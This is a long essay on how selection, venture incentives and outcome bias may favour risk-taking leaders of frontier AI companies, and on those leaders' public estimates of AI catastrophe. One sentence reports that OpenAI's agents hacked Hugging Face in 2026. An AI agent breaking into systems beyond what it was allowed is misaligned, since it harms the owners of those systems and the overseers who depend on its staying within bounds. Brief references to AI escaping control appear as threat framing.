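Manso followed people over three decades using a US national survey of more than 12,000 men and women who were between 14 and 22 when it began. According to the website CEO Blog Nation, just over half of the spells of self-employment in his data lasted two years or less, and people who had tried it earned more over their lifetimes than similar people who hadn't, mostly through higher wages after they returned to employment. Manso told the magazine Entrepreneur that failing "doesn't hurt your lifetime prospects." He could match people only on characteristics that the survey recorded, so some of the difference may come from the sort of person who tries self-employment. Dillon and Stanton modelled the choice to try self-employment over a whole career and found that the option to return to employment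 was valuable enough to reverse the earlier conclusion that the median man should expect to earn less in self-employment.

For founders with venture capital, the worst of the financial risk comes early, even if they stay with the company. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton found that the cash pay of founders who serve as chief executive rises substantially once the company has developed its product.

Manso's argument weakens the inference that founders must be gamblers or deluded, but it doesn't account for the third of Cooper's owners who were certain they would succeed. It also holds only if the founder and the labour market survive the failure. An AI researcher whose startup runs out of money can probably find another well-paid job, but there would be no job to return to after an AI catastrophe.

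### Why venture investors want long shots

Founders of frontier AI companies also need investors, who have their own reasons to favour bold plans. Venture investors lose money on the vast majority of their investments and make their returns on the rare company that succeeds enormously, such as Google or Airbnb (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*).

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. If it backs careful founders, each company reliably returns $1.3 million, for a total of $130 million. If it backs bold founders, each company has a 2 percent chance of returning $100 million and otherwise returns nothing. Together, the bold companies return $200 million on average, and there is an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The fund does better on average with the bold founders, even though each has a 98 percent chance of failing.

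The fund in this example holds so many companies that it can tolerate uncertainty to get the higher average, but it doesn't seek uncertainty for its own sake. Investors do gain from uncertainty itself when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose one plan is certain to make a company worth $10 million. Another has an even chance of making it worth $30 million or of doing $20 million of damage that the company cannot pay for. The second plan is worth $5 million on average when everyone's gains and losses are counted, but $15 million to the investors, because they can lose no more than their stake.

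This gives investors a reason to fund bold plans, but a founder who bets a company on an unproven product may still test its safety thoroughly. Investors who choose founders for their appetite for commercial risk could also end up with leaders who accept other kinds of risk, but the studies of payoffs contain no evidence either way.

The investors' reasoning wouldn't apply to an AI catastrophe, because a fund can write off a failed company only if the other 99 survive, and a failure that killed everyone would destroy the whole fund. Hall and Woodward's work gives some reason to think that investors care about losses they can't spread. It found that outside investors in venture capital earned substantially more than they would have from public companies, and that most of the excess was a reward for bearing risk.

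Each additional bold founder improves a fund's chances, because the fund needs only one success. But humanity needs to avoid even one catastrophe, so it is worse off with each additional company that risks causing one. If five companies each ran an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.6 percent.

Most startups, including most AI startups, could not cause a catastrophe, and society gains when investors let them try unlikely ideas. The benefits of AI would also reach many people besides the investors, who may therefore sometimes underfund valuable gambles. The case against the venture investor's approach therefore applies only to the few companies whose mistakes could be irreversible, and more to their safety decisions than to their choice of products.

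Investors would also die in a catastrophe, which should make them more careful than their financial stake alone would. But an investor may see little point in refusing to invest if she expects someone else to provide the money, much like an engineer who keeps his job because another company would continue the work.

### Confidence about controlling AI

Founders can underestimate the danger of AI without being fond of risk or generally overconfident. Suppose ten capable teams consider building a powerful system that has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster, and their honest estimates of that chance range from 2 to 20 percent. If only the teams with estimates below 5 percent go ahead, everyone who builds the system will have underestimated the risk, even if the ten estimates were right on average. Philosophers call this selection effect the unilateralist's curse.

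A founder can also think that AI is very dangerous but that her own company is an exception. Cooper's owners similarly rated their own businesses well above others like them. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong is about civilisation as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much danger he thinks Anthropic adds, or whether he thinks it reduces the total. He could be right that his company is safer than its rivals. But people who leave one leading AI laboratory to start another are competing with others who are just as talented and may be just as sure that they are the careful ones. Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers lost money in that situation.

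A poor firm can make a profit if its rivals are worse, but a company that is more careful than its rivals could still lose control of its AI. Controlling a system more capable than its makers looks hard, and people tend to overrate their own performance on hard tasks even when they don't expect to beat anyone else.

A founder who would refuse a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, herself included, might go ahead if she believed the chance was one in a thousand. Her wish to live would not stop her, because the risk would seem small to her. A shopkeeper who overrates his prospects finds out when customers don't come, usually in time to do something else. An AI founder needs to find out from failures that people can survive, such as a test in which a weaker system escapes its controls, and from people who don't share her confidence and have the authority to run such tests.

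## Does success promote lucky risk-takers?

Even if founders were no bolder than anyone else and nobody had any skill, the people at the very top of business could still be mostly risk-takers.

### A thousand people and five coin flips

Suppose 1,000 people have one unit of money each. Half keep it, and the other 500 stake everything on a coin flip that either doubles their money or loses it all. The winners stake everything again, for five flips in total. The table gives the average result after each flip, rounded to whole people.

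| Flips so far | Gamblers still solvent | Units each of them holds | Gamblers' share of solvent people | Gamblers' share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 250 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 125 | 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 63 | 8 | 11% | 50% |
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 6% | 50% |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 3% | 50% |

A gambler has a one-in-32 chance of winning all five flips, so about 16 of the 500 do. These 16 hold half the wealth and fill the top 16 places, although they make up only 3 percent of the people who still have any money and were no more skilled than the people they overtook.

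If a company drew its next leader at random from everyone still solvent, it would get a gambler about 3 percent of the time, but if it drew from the 16 richest, it would always get one. The Chinese chief executives Holm and colleagues studied only had to keep ordinary firms alive, which favours caution, whereas the founders of frontier AI companies had to outdo nearly everyone else trying to raise money, which favours gamblers.

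If only 100 of the 1,000 gambled, there would still be a 96 percent chance that at least one of them won all five flips and became the richest person. But the longer they gamble, the more likely they are to lose everything. If all 500 gamblers went on for ten flips, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of them had anything left. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would keep taking bets of roughly this kind.

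Winning might also make people more cautious, because someone with 32 units has more to lose than someone with one. The people at the top would then be former gamblers, who would be less worrying than people who still gamble.

### Failures that nobody sees

People often try to learn how to succeed by studying those who did, which leaves out the 484 gamblers who lost everything. In *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell, now a professor of behavioural science at Warwick Business School, argued that risky practices can seem to improve performance even if they make no difference on average, because the firms they ruined are no longer there to study. A journalist who interviewed everyone still solvent after five flips would find that the gamblers had 32 times as much money as the cautious people. If she also tracked down the people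 who had lost everything, she would find that gamblers and cautious people averaged one unit each.

According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell got the idea at a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised them for persisting after early failures and for winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that someone would need the same qualities to "fail spectacularly", since a person who gives up on a bad idea, or can't persuade anyone to fund it, loses much less. Anyone who raises billions of dollars to train AI models must have these qualities too, whether or not the plan is good.

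### The most successful may not be the most skilled

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, found conditions in which the most successful people are not the most skilled on average, even when people differ in skill. They simulated five million players in a game of 50 rounds. Winning one round made a player more likely to win the next, and the strength of this effect varied. The players who finished top were about five percentage points less skilled than players further down, according to The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist*.

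A simpler game shows how this can happen. Suppose a player's skill is her chance of winning a round, and skills are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Half the players play 50 separate rounds. The other half play one round, and its result counts 50 times. Hardly anyone wins 50 separate rounds, so 96 percent of the players with perfect scores come from the half who needed to win only once. Players with perfect scores have an average skill of about 68 percent, while players with 45 wins, who must have played separate rounds, average about 88 percent.

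Early success can have lasting effects outside simulations. In an experiment by Salganik and colleagues, eight separate groups of people could listen to and download the same 48 songs from a website that displayed popular songs prominently. A song of medium quality became the most popular in one group because it happened to do well early. Similarly, an AI company that impresses investors early can buy more computing power and hire more researchers, which makes further success more likely. It's unclear how much of any company's lead comes from this.

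The 2012 result applies when observers don't know how strongly success feeds on itself, as Denrell and Liu (2021) point out in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*. They show that quality can instead rise with success, fall in the middle and rise again at the top. Average audience ratings for action and adventure films followed this pattern as ticket sales rose. A film that opens in many cinemas and sells only moderately well has probably wasted its advantage. On this account, the biggest winners are still good on average, and we should be more sceptical of people who had every advantage and did only fairly well.

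*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that repeated selection can first raise and then lower the average skill of survivors, even if skill is unrelated to risk-taking. This happens when luck carries over from one period to the next and extreme luck is fairly common, because only extremely lucky people then last many rounds.

### Bold predictions that came true

Leaders also win admiration for foreseeing what others missed. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who trust a hunch predict them often and are occasionally right.

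Suppose five of 100 new products will become hits. A bold manager names 40 future hits and gets four right. A careful manager names two and gets one right. Anyone who remembers only the hits they predicted correctly will admire the bold manager. But counting both wrong picks and missed hits, she was wrong about 37 products, and the careful manager was wrong about five.

Denrell and Fang found evidence for this in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists. Keohane (2011) reports in *That guy who called the big one?* that they used forecasts made between July 2002 and July 2005 and counted them as extreme if they were at least 20 percent above or below the average. The economists who were best at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, raised his growth and inflation forecasts for 2005 after visiting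 a company that couldn't meet demand for its $250 jeans. He came first that year, after finishing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two years.

Fang warns, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, that companies may promote managers who made a series of extreme predictions by intuition and neglected the available data. Forecasting inflation is an imperfect comparison with founding a company, though, because a founder who predicts that a product will succeed can work to make it succeed, while an economist can do little to make a forecast come true.

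### Judging a decision by its result

Boards and investors might correct for luck if they judged leaders by what those leaders knew when they made their decisions. Psychologists have found that people struggle to do this even when they have all the relevant information. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 American undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although the odds were the same in both cases.

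In another experiment, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They knew that a fair roulette wheel had determined the result.

Outcomes also influenced whom people would trust with the next decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. A red card would win each of them $20, and a black card would win nothing. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the proportion in the other was unknown. The classmate drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. When the classmate won, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

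In some versions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck held more black cards, but not after a red one. The losers had therefore made better decisions than the winners, but students still preferred the winners. However, more than half of the 111 students didn't change their minds. In another experiment, participants rated a doctor's competence from 0 to 100, and a good result added only about 3.4 points. That average excluded anyone who thought the result should count, so even people who rejected the bias in principle showed some of it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

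Baron and Hershey point out that results are useful evidence about a decision-maker when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Boards are usually in that position. The bias is giving results more weight than they deserve. Baron and Hershey also remark that we rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turned out well. If an AI company rushes its safety tests and nothing goes wrong, its directors may conclude that the leader judged the risk correctly, when the company may only have been lucky.

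### How boards treat luck

Companies reward chief executives for luck as well as performance. Oil prices are a good test because no single executive controls them. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that oil company chief executives' pay rose about as much with a dollar of profit from luck as with any other dollar of profit. Better-governed companies paid less for luck. *As Luck Would Have It* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) reported that a 10 percent rise in the oil price was still associated with a 2 percent rise in executive pay at American energy companies.

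Boards also dismiss chief executives for bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. Boards were about twice as likely to force out a chief executive when the industry was doing very badly (10th percentile) as when it was doing very well (90th percentile). Some of these dismissals may have been reasonable, because a downturn can expose weaknesses that good times hid. But if boards often dismiss the unlucky, the executives who remain will be luckier than average.

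*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models how managers become CEOs. In the model, managers compete for promotion by running projects, and the board can't observe their ability, so it infers ability from their results. Overconfident managers underestimate risk, so they choose riskier projects. Their results vary more, which makes them more likely to have the best result and be promoted.

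Suppose ten equally able managers compete, and one manager's results have twice the standard deviation of the others'. If results are normally distributed, that manager will come first about 24 percent of the time, rather than the 10 percent expected from ability alone. She will come last just as often, but a company choosing a chief executive considers only the top performers.

The board in Goel and Thakor's model tries to maximise the company's value, and it may do well to promote a lucky risk-taker. A chief executive who dislikes risk will reject some projects that shareholders would want, and moderate overconfidence offsets this caution. Too much overconfidence destroys value, and the board dismisses chief executives who have far too much or far too little. Shareholders who can spread their money across many companies would accept more overconfidence than people who might die in an AI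 catastrophe.

A board can partly control how much risk its managers take. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, analyse contests in which candidates choose how much risk to take. They find that lowering the standard for selection reduces the incentive to gamble, so selection depends more on ability. A company that promotes several solid performers may therefore end up with abler managers than one that promotes only the top performer.

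### Founders who succeed twice

If success were all luck, founders who had succeeded once would be no more likely than others to succeed the next time. Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and colleagues tested this in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), which studied American founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had already succeeded had about a 30 percent chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with roughly 20 percent for first-time founders and for those who had failed before. The successful founders were particularly good at choosing the right industry at the right time.

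This is good evidence that some success comes from skill, and the difference in skill may be larger than the ten-point gap suggests. Suppose half of founders are strong and succeed 36 percent of the time, while the other half are weak and succeed 8 percent of the time. Overall, 22 percent of first attempts would succeed. Founders who succeeded the first time would have a 31 percent chance of succeeding again, and those who failed would have about a 20 percent chance of succeeding the next time, which is close to what Gompers and colleagues found. Even so, 18 percent of the founders who succeeded the first time would be weak.

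Repeat success may have explanations other than skill. Gompers and colleagues note that suppliers and customers may commit more to a founder who has already succeeded, which makes another success more likely. A lasting taste for risk could also contribute, because founders who always choose bold plans may have both more companies that go public and more complete failures.

### The earlier bets of AI leaders

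Musk's career looks much like the coin-flip example. He put more than half of what he made from his first company, Zip2, into an online bank that became part of PayPal. He then put nearly all of the roughly $180 million he made from PayPal into SpaceX, Tesla and a solar company, SolarCity. By the summer of 2008, SpaceX's first three rocket launches had failed, Tesla was running out of money, and Musk was borrowing from friends to cover his living costs. He split what he had left between SpaceX and Tesla instead of putting it all into one. SpaceX's fourth rocket reached orbit that September. In December, NASA awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract, and Tesla closed a funding round on Christmas Eve, when by Musk's account it was days from missing payroll.

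Musk has said that he gave each company less than a 10 percent chance of success when he started. If that was right and their fortunes were independent, the chance that both would succeed was less than 1 percent. So he was either extremely lucky or better than he thought. His account also suggests that he knew the odds and accepted them, like Ana in the puzzle example, although people can misremember their expectations after they win. His forecasts resemble those of Denrell and Fang's bold economists. He was right about reusable rockets and electric cars when many experts doubted him, but in 2019 he wrongly predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

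Altman's rise doesn't fit the example so well. His first company, the location-sharing app Loopt, sold in 2012 for about $43 million, not much more than investors had put in. Two years later, he became president of Y Combinator, which invests in young startups. Its founders had known him for years and didn't have to judge him by Loopt's result. He later made large personal bets, investing $375 million in the nuclear fusion company Helion and $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on extending human life, in 2021. He told MIT Technology Review that he had put all his liquid wealth into the two. But he was already running OpenAI by then, so those bets can't explain how he got there.

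Amodei made his name partly through a bold forecast. In 2020 he and other OpenAI researchers published measurements suggesting that language models would keep improving predictably as companies made them larger. Larger models have since borne this out several times, which is evidence that he is good at predicting what AI will be able to do. It is much weaker evidence that he can judge how dangerous AI will be, because nobody has yet been able to check forecasts of AI catastrophe against a record of such catastrophes.

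We can't separate luck from skill in a handful of careers like these, partly because we chose them after they had succeeded. If 10,000 founders each made three independent bets with a one-in-five chance of winning, about 80 would win all three by luck alone, and each would have an impressive career. To know how much credit Musk deserves, we would need to find everyone who made similar bets and lost, but few people keep track of them. His bets also weren't independent, since each success paid for the next attempt and made investors more willing to back it. Studying the same few people more carefully wouldn't solve this, because each has only one career.

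A history of winning could still affect how these leaders behave. Baron and Hershey suggest that people who judge their own decisions by the results may become "smug in their success", although they didn't test this. A leader who came close to ruin and won might conclude that danger is usually survivable. But all of those earlier bets were survivable. If losing a bet on AI would kill everyone, anyone alive to look back on it would have won, however bad the odds had been.

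## What have AI leaders said about betting on catastrophe?

A leader's past bets on rockets or startups are weak evidence of whether they would gamble on an AI catastrophe. Their public remarks are more direct evidence, though people joke, change their minds and play to an audience. A remark can show that the speaker thinks catastrophe is likely, that they would go ahead anyway, or neither. People who repeat these remarks often mistake an admission of danger for a willingness to accept it.

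### Altman from 2015 to 2026

In June 2015, Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, said while answering questions at an Airbnb conference that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that in the meantime there would be "great companies". He also said that if he were Barack Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research (Weinberger, 2015, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*). Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* gives a longer version of the quote, in which he hedged the prediction with "sort of". Shin (2023) interprets the remark as at least partly a joke.

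Read literally, the remark shows that Altman thought the risk was very high and cheerfully accepted it. He did take the danger seriously, because four months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It is harder to establish that he accepted the risk from a quip he made before he was running an AI company. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that he was picturing his friends and their children dead when he said it. If they are right, he was repeating an exciting idea that he didn't fully believe, rather than believing it and liking the odds.

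Most of Altman's later remarks are milder. In early 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out", but said he worried more about accidental misuse. That November, shortly before OpenAI's board removed him, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* In October 2025 he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about AI taking over on purpose.

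On 30 July 2026, a reporter in Washington asked Sam Altman for the odds that AI would wipe out humanity. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he called them "very low" and refused to give a number or a range. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face less than three weeks earlier. In September, he and Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council to set controls on AI, according to PBS News' *AI firm leaders tell UN Security Council* (2026).

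These positions are compatible, since even a very small chance of killing everyone could justify international controls. But if Altman sincerely thinks the odds are very low, his decision to carry on shows little about his risk tolerance. Obsolete suggests that he and Amodei became more optimistic in public because larger companies face more pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but it acknowledges that their views may really have changed.

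### The odds that leaders give

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, but Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella did not. The statement did not estimate the probability of extinction, and someone who put the risk at 1 percent would have had good reason to sign it.

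Some leaders have been more specific. The table also includes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

| Speaker | Date | Odds | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind co-founder | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
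| Elon Musk | February 2025 | 20% | Human "annihilation" by AI |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Sam Altman | July 2026 | "Very low" | AI wiping out humanity |
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | 0% | The world ending by 2030 |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Before September 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI |

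These people were estimating different things. Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that leave most people alive, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* counts both terrorists with AI-designed weapons and AI that escapes control as routes to "doom". Huang's figure covers only about four years, so it doesn't strictly contradict someone who expects serious danger in the 2040s.

Hassabis has declined to put a number on the risk of catastrophe. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that a figure would imply a precision nobody has, but that the risk was certainly not zero and probably not negligible. TIME quotes him saying earlier that year that the people leading this technology had a "huge amount of responsibility", and "probably too much". Neither remark shows how much risk he would accept.

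For comparison, in a late 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent. The average was about 16 percent, because some researchers gave very high numbers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

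Musk and Amodei see more danger than the typical researcher, but their views are well within the normal range. Huang's confidence is much rarer among researchers, although the question they answered had no 2030 deadline.

The survey is rough evidence. Only about 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and they answered before the large advances of the past three years. When AI Impacts asked a different group specifically about extinction caused by humans failing to control AI, the median rose to 10 percent, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. If experts' answers depend that much on wording, a chief executive's 20 or 25 percent is best read as "a serious possibility".

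### Who has said they would accept the risk?

Musk has come closest to saying he would accept a risk of catastrophe. At the launch of xAI's model Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

The argument from survival assumes that developers want to live, but Musk treated being there for the ending as a consolation. He had also said, however, that he joined the race only because it would happen anyway. Someone can resign himself to a danger he thinks he can't prevent without wanting to gamble on it, although building a competing company goes beyond resignation.

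In March 2025 Amodei told an audience that almost every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife", because humanity might lose control of AI if companies built it too fast, and authoritarian countries could win if they built it too slowly. Altman made a similar argument to the comedian Theo Von in July 2025, describing a race in which someone else would move quickly if OpenAI did not, and might care less about the consequences (Fortune, 2025). Both men accept some risk on the assumption that restraint by their own company would not make the world safer. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down, which fits that reasoning.

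Yudkowsky and Soares compare Amodei's odds with the standard for bridges, which engineers generally design to have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. A 10 percent risk is 10,000 times that limit. The comparison shows how far AI development is from ordinary engineering practice. But it doesn't show that Amodei is 10,000 times as reckless as a bridge engineer, because an engineer who refuses a dangerous job doesn't usually expect a rival to build a worse bridge soon after.

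Larry Page, Google's co-founder, may hold a rarer view. According to people who have described his private conversations, he dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist" and saw superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. Someone who believed this would not see extinction as a loss, so his own stake in surviving would do little to restrain him. These accounts are second-hand, and Page may have meant something less extreme.

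### Leaders who worry about missing out

Huang told CBS News that frightening people about AI was "irresponsible", and Eastern Eye reports that he questioned the motives of technology leaders who want more regulation. In 2023 he told the New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology and that it was no different from how microwaves work. His remarks don't show that he thinks the risk is high or that he would accept a high risk.

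When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said that nothing Meta or others were working on for the next year came close to posing an existential risk. In September 2025 he said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that spending too little and falling behind was the greater risk. Pichai said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

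Both men were talking about commercial or social opportunity. Zuckerberg's remark shows that he would risk a great deal of Meta's money, but not whether he would risk lives. It belongs with the evidence on how companies behave when they fear losing a race.

Leaders' views on policy roughly follow their stated fears. *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo, 2026) reports that when several of them met President Trump on 29 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta had not supported one. This suggests that leaders believe the odds of catastrophe they give. But their business interests could also explain these positions, since a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and a pause would hurt a company that is trying to catch up more than one that is ahead.

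### Bankman-Fried's double or nothing

The plainest public defence of betting the world came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange rather than an AI company. On his podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that the extra Earth was a real gain and not a place people would have settled anyway. When Cowen objected that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

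His reasoning follows from caring only about the average outcome. One round is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths on average, slightly more than the one Earth he would keep by refusing. Playing also has the higher average in every later round, so he never has a reason to stop.

But he must win every round. The chance of winning ten in a row is 0.51^10, or about one in 840. The average after ten rounds is still 1.22 Earths, because that small chance yields 1,024 Earths and every other outcome leaves none. After 100 rounds, the average would be about 7.2 Earths, but the chance that anyone was alive would be less than one in a billion billion billion.

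An investor with the same small advantage could avoid ruin by betting about 2 percent of her money on each flip. Nobody can bet just 2 percent of humanity's survival, so the usual way of managing repeated risks isn't available.

Repetition also matters for the odds that AI leaders give, because they rarely specify whether a number covers one system or the whole development of AI. If a 25 percent risk covers the whole development of AI, humanity has a 75 percent chance of surviving. If it applied separately to each of ten generations of AI, the chance of surviving all ten would be under 6 percent. Amodei seems to mean his figure to cover the whole development of AI.

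Bankman-Fried should count as a separate case because he never led an AI company, though he helped fund one. FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, months before it collapsed, and a jury later convicted him of fraud over his use of customers' money. The administrators who took over FTX sold the Anthropic stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, making it one of his best bets. His investment doesn't show that people with his views usually fund AI companies, or that Anthropic's founders shared those views.

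### What Jacob Coxon said about private fears

Leaders' public statements might understate their fears. Jacob Coxon made that claim on 8 September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers, whom he did not name, choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

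Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first "despite the risk". If he is right, the problem at OpenAI is mainly that people underestimate the risk, while people at Anthropic see it and accept it because of the race.

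Anthropic declined to comment, but two of its employees replied in public. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He thought the company was trying its best but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that current models pose a low risk but that he fears much more capable ones, which AI systems might help build. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks's remark nearly confirms Coxon's claim about executives, although neither he nor Hubinger described any private conversation.

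Sceptics attacked Coxon's standing. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). RadarOnline's *This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined* (2026) puts his time at Anthropic at four months, and Bremmer did not mention Coxon's years at OpenAI. RadarOnline is a weak source, but it also reports details that bear on Coxon's motives. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so resigning cost him money, and he still holds shares in OpenAI, which his warnings could hurt. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor.

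His description of OpenAI may be too sweeping. That same month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the times called for "extreme caution". Paul Christiano, who had just joined its board, wrote that building superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanently losing control of it.

An earlier anonymous account supports Coxon's claim that the fear is sincere. An employee at a leading AI company told the journalist behind Obsolete that he had discussed extinction with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings", and that it was usually a genuine concern. Coxon and this employee could still both be describing a circle of worried friends. If they are right about executives, leaders may privately put the odds of catastrophe higher than public estimates such as Altman's "very low", and be going ahead anyway.

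### Is talk of doom a form of marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies call their products terrifyingly powerful to advertise them. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messages after Coxon's resignation might be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's sale could value it at $2 trillion. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate and has cultivated a myth of genius inventors whose work is dangerous because it is so brilliant.

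If the objection is right, the leaders' stated odds of catastrophe are inflated, and we can't use them to show that anyone is knowingly gambling. We would also expect the companies with the most to sell to talk about doom the most. But Obsolete reviews the heads of the largest technology companies and finds that, at the end of 2024, only Musk had explicitly said that AI might end humanity. Most of the others denied it or avoided the subject. In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting partly to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Altman expressed less fear in public as OpenAI became more valuable, even though marketing would have given him a reason to express more.

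Warning of catastrophe is also an odd way to sell a product. Derek Thompson repeats the economics writer Noah Smith's question about why an industry would advertise that its product might kill its customers. Hall said she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values. Hubinger's post seems especially unlikely to be promotion because, as Dagens PS's Swedish commentary *Anthropic-chefen* observes, his job is to solve the problem and he was admitting that he had no solution.

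The objection is stronger for the early years. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015, calling AI a threat to the world could win attention and tens of millions of dollars from worried donors. Even now, a leader may believe in the danger and also notice that saying so makes the company sound important. Sincerity and self-interest are hard to tell apart when both lead to the same statement, so the most informative remarks are those that go against the speaker's interests.

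### Are the quotations chosen for being striking?

Altman's 2015 joke has circulated for more than a decade, while his later reassurances get much less attention. Tom's Guide complains that people share the joke without its date or its second half, but the second half, about great companies, makes him sound more careless.

Other quotations lose a qualification when people shorten them. Legg added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well. In an earlier interview, Amodei put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, then said there was a 75 to 90 percent chance of everything going fine. Quoting only the reassuring parts could make the same men sound complacent.

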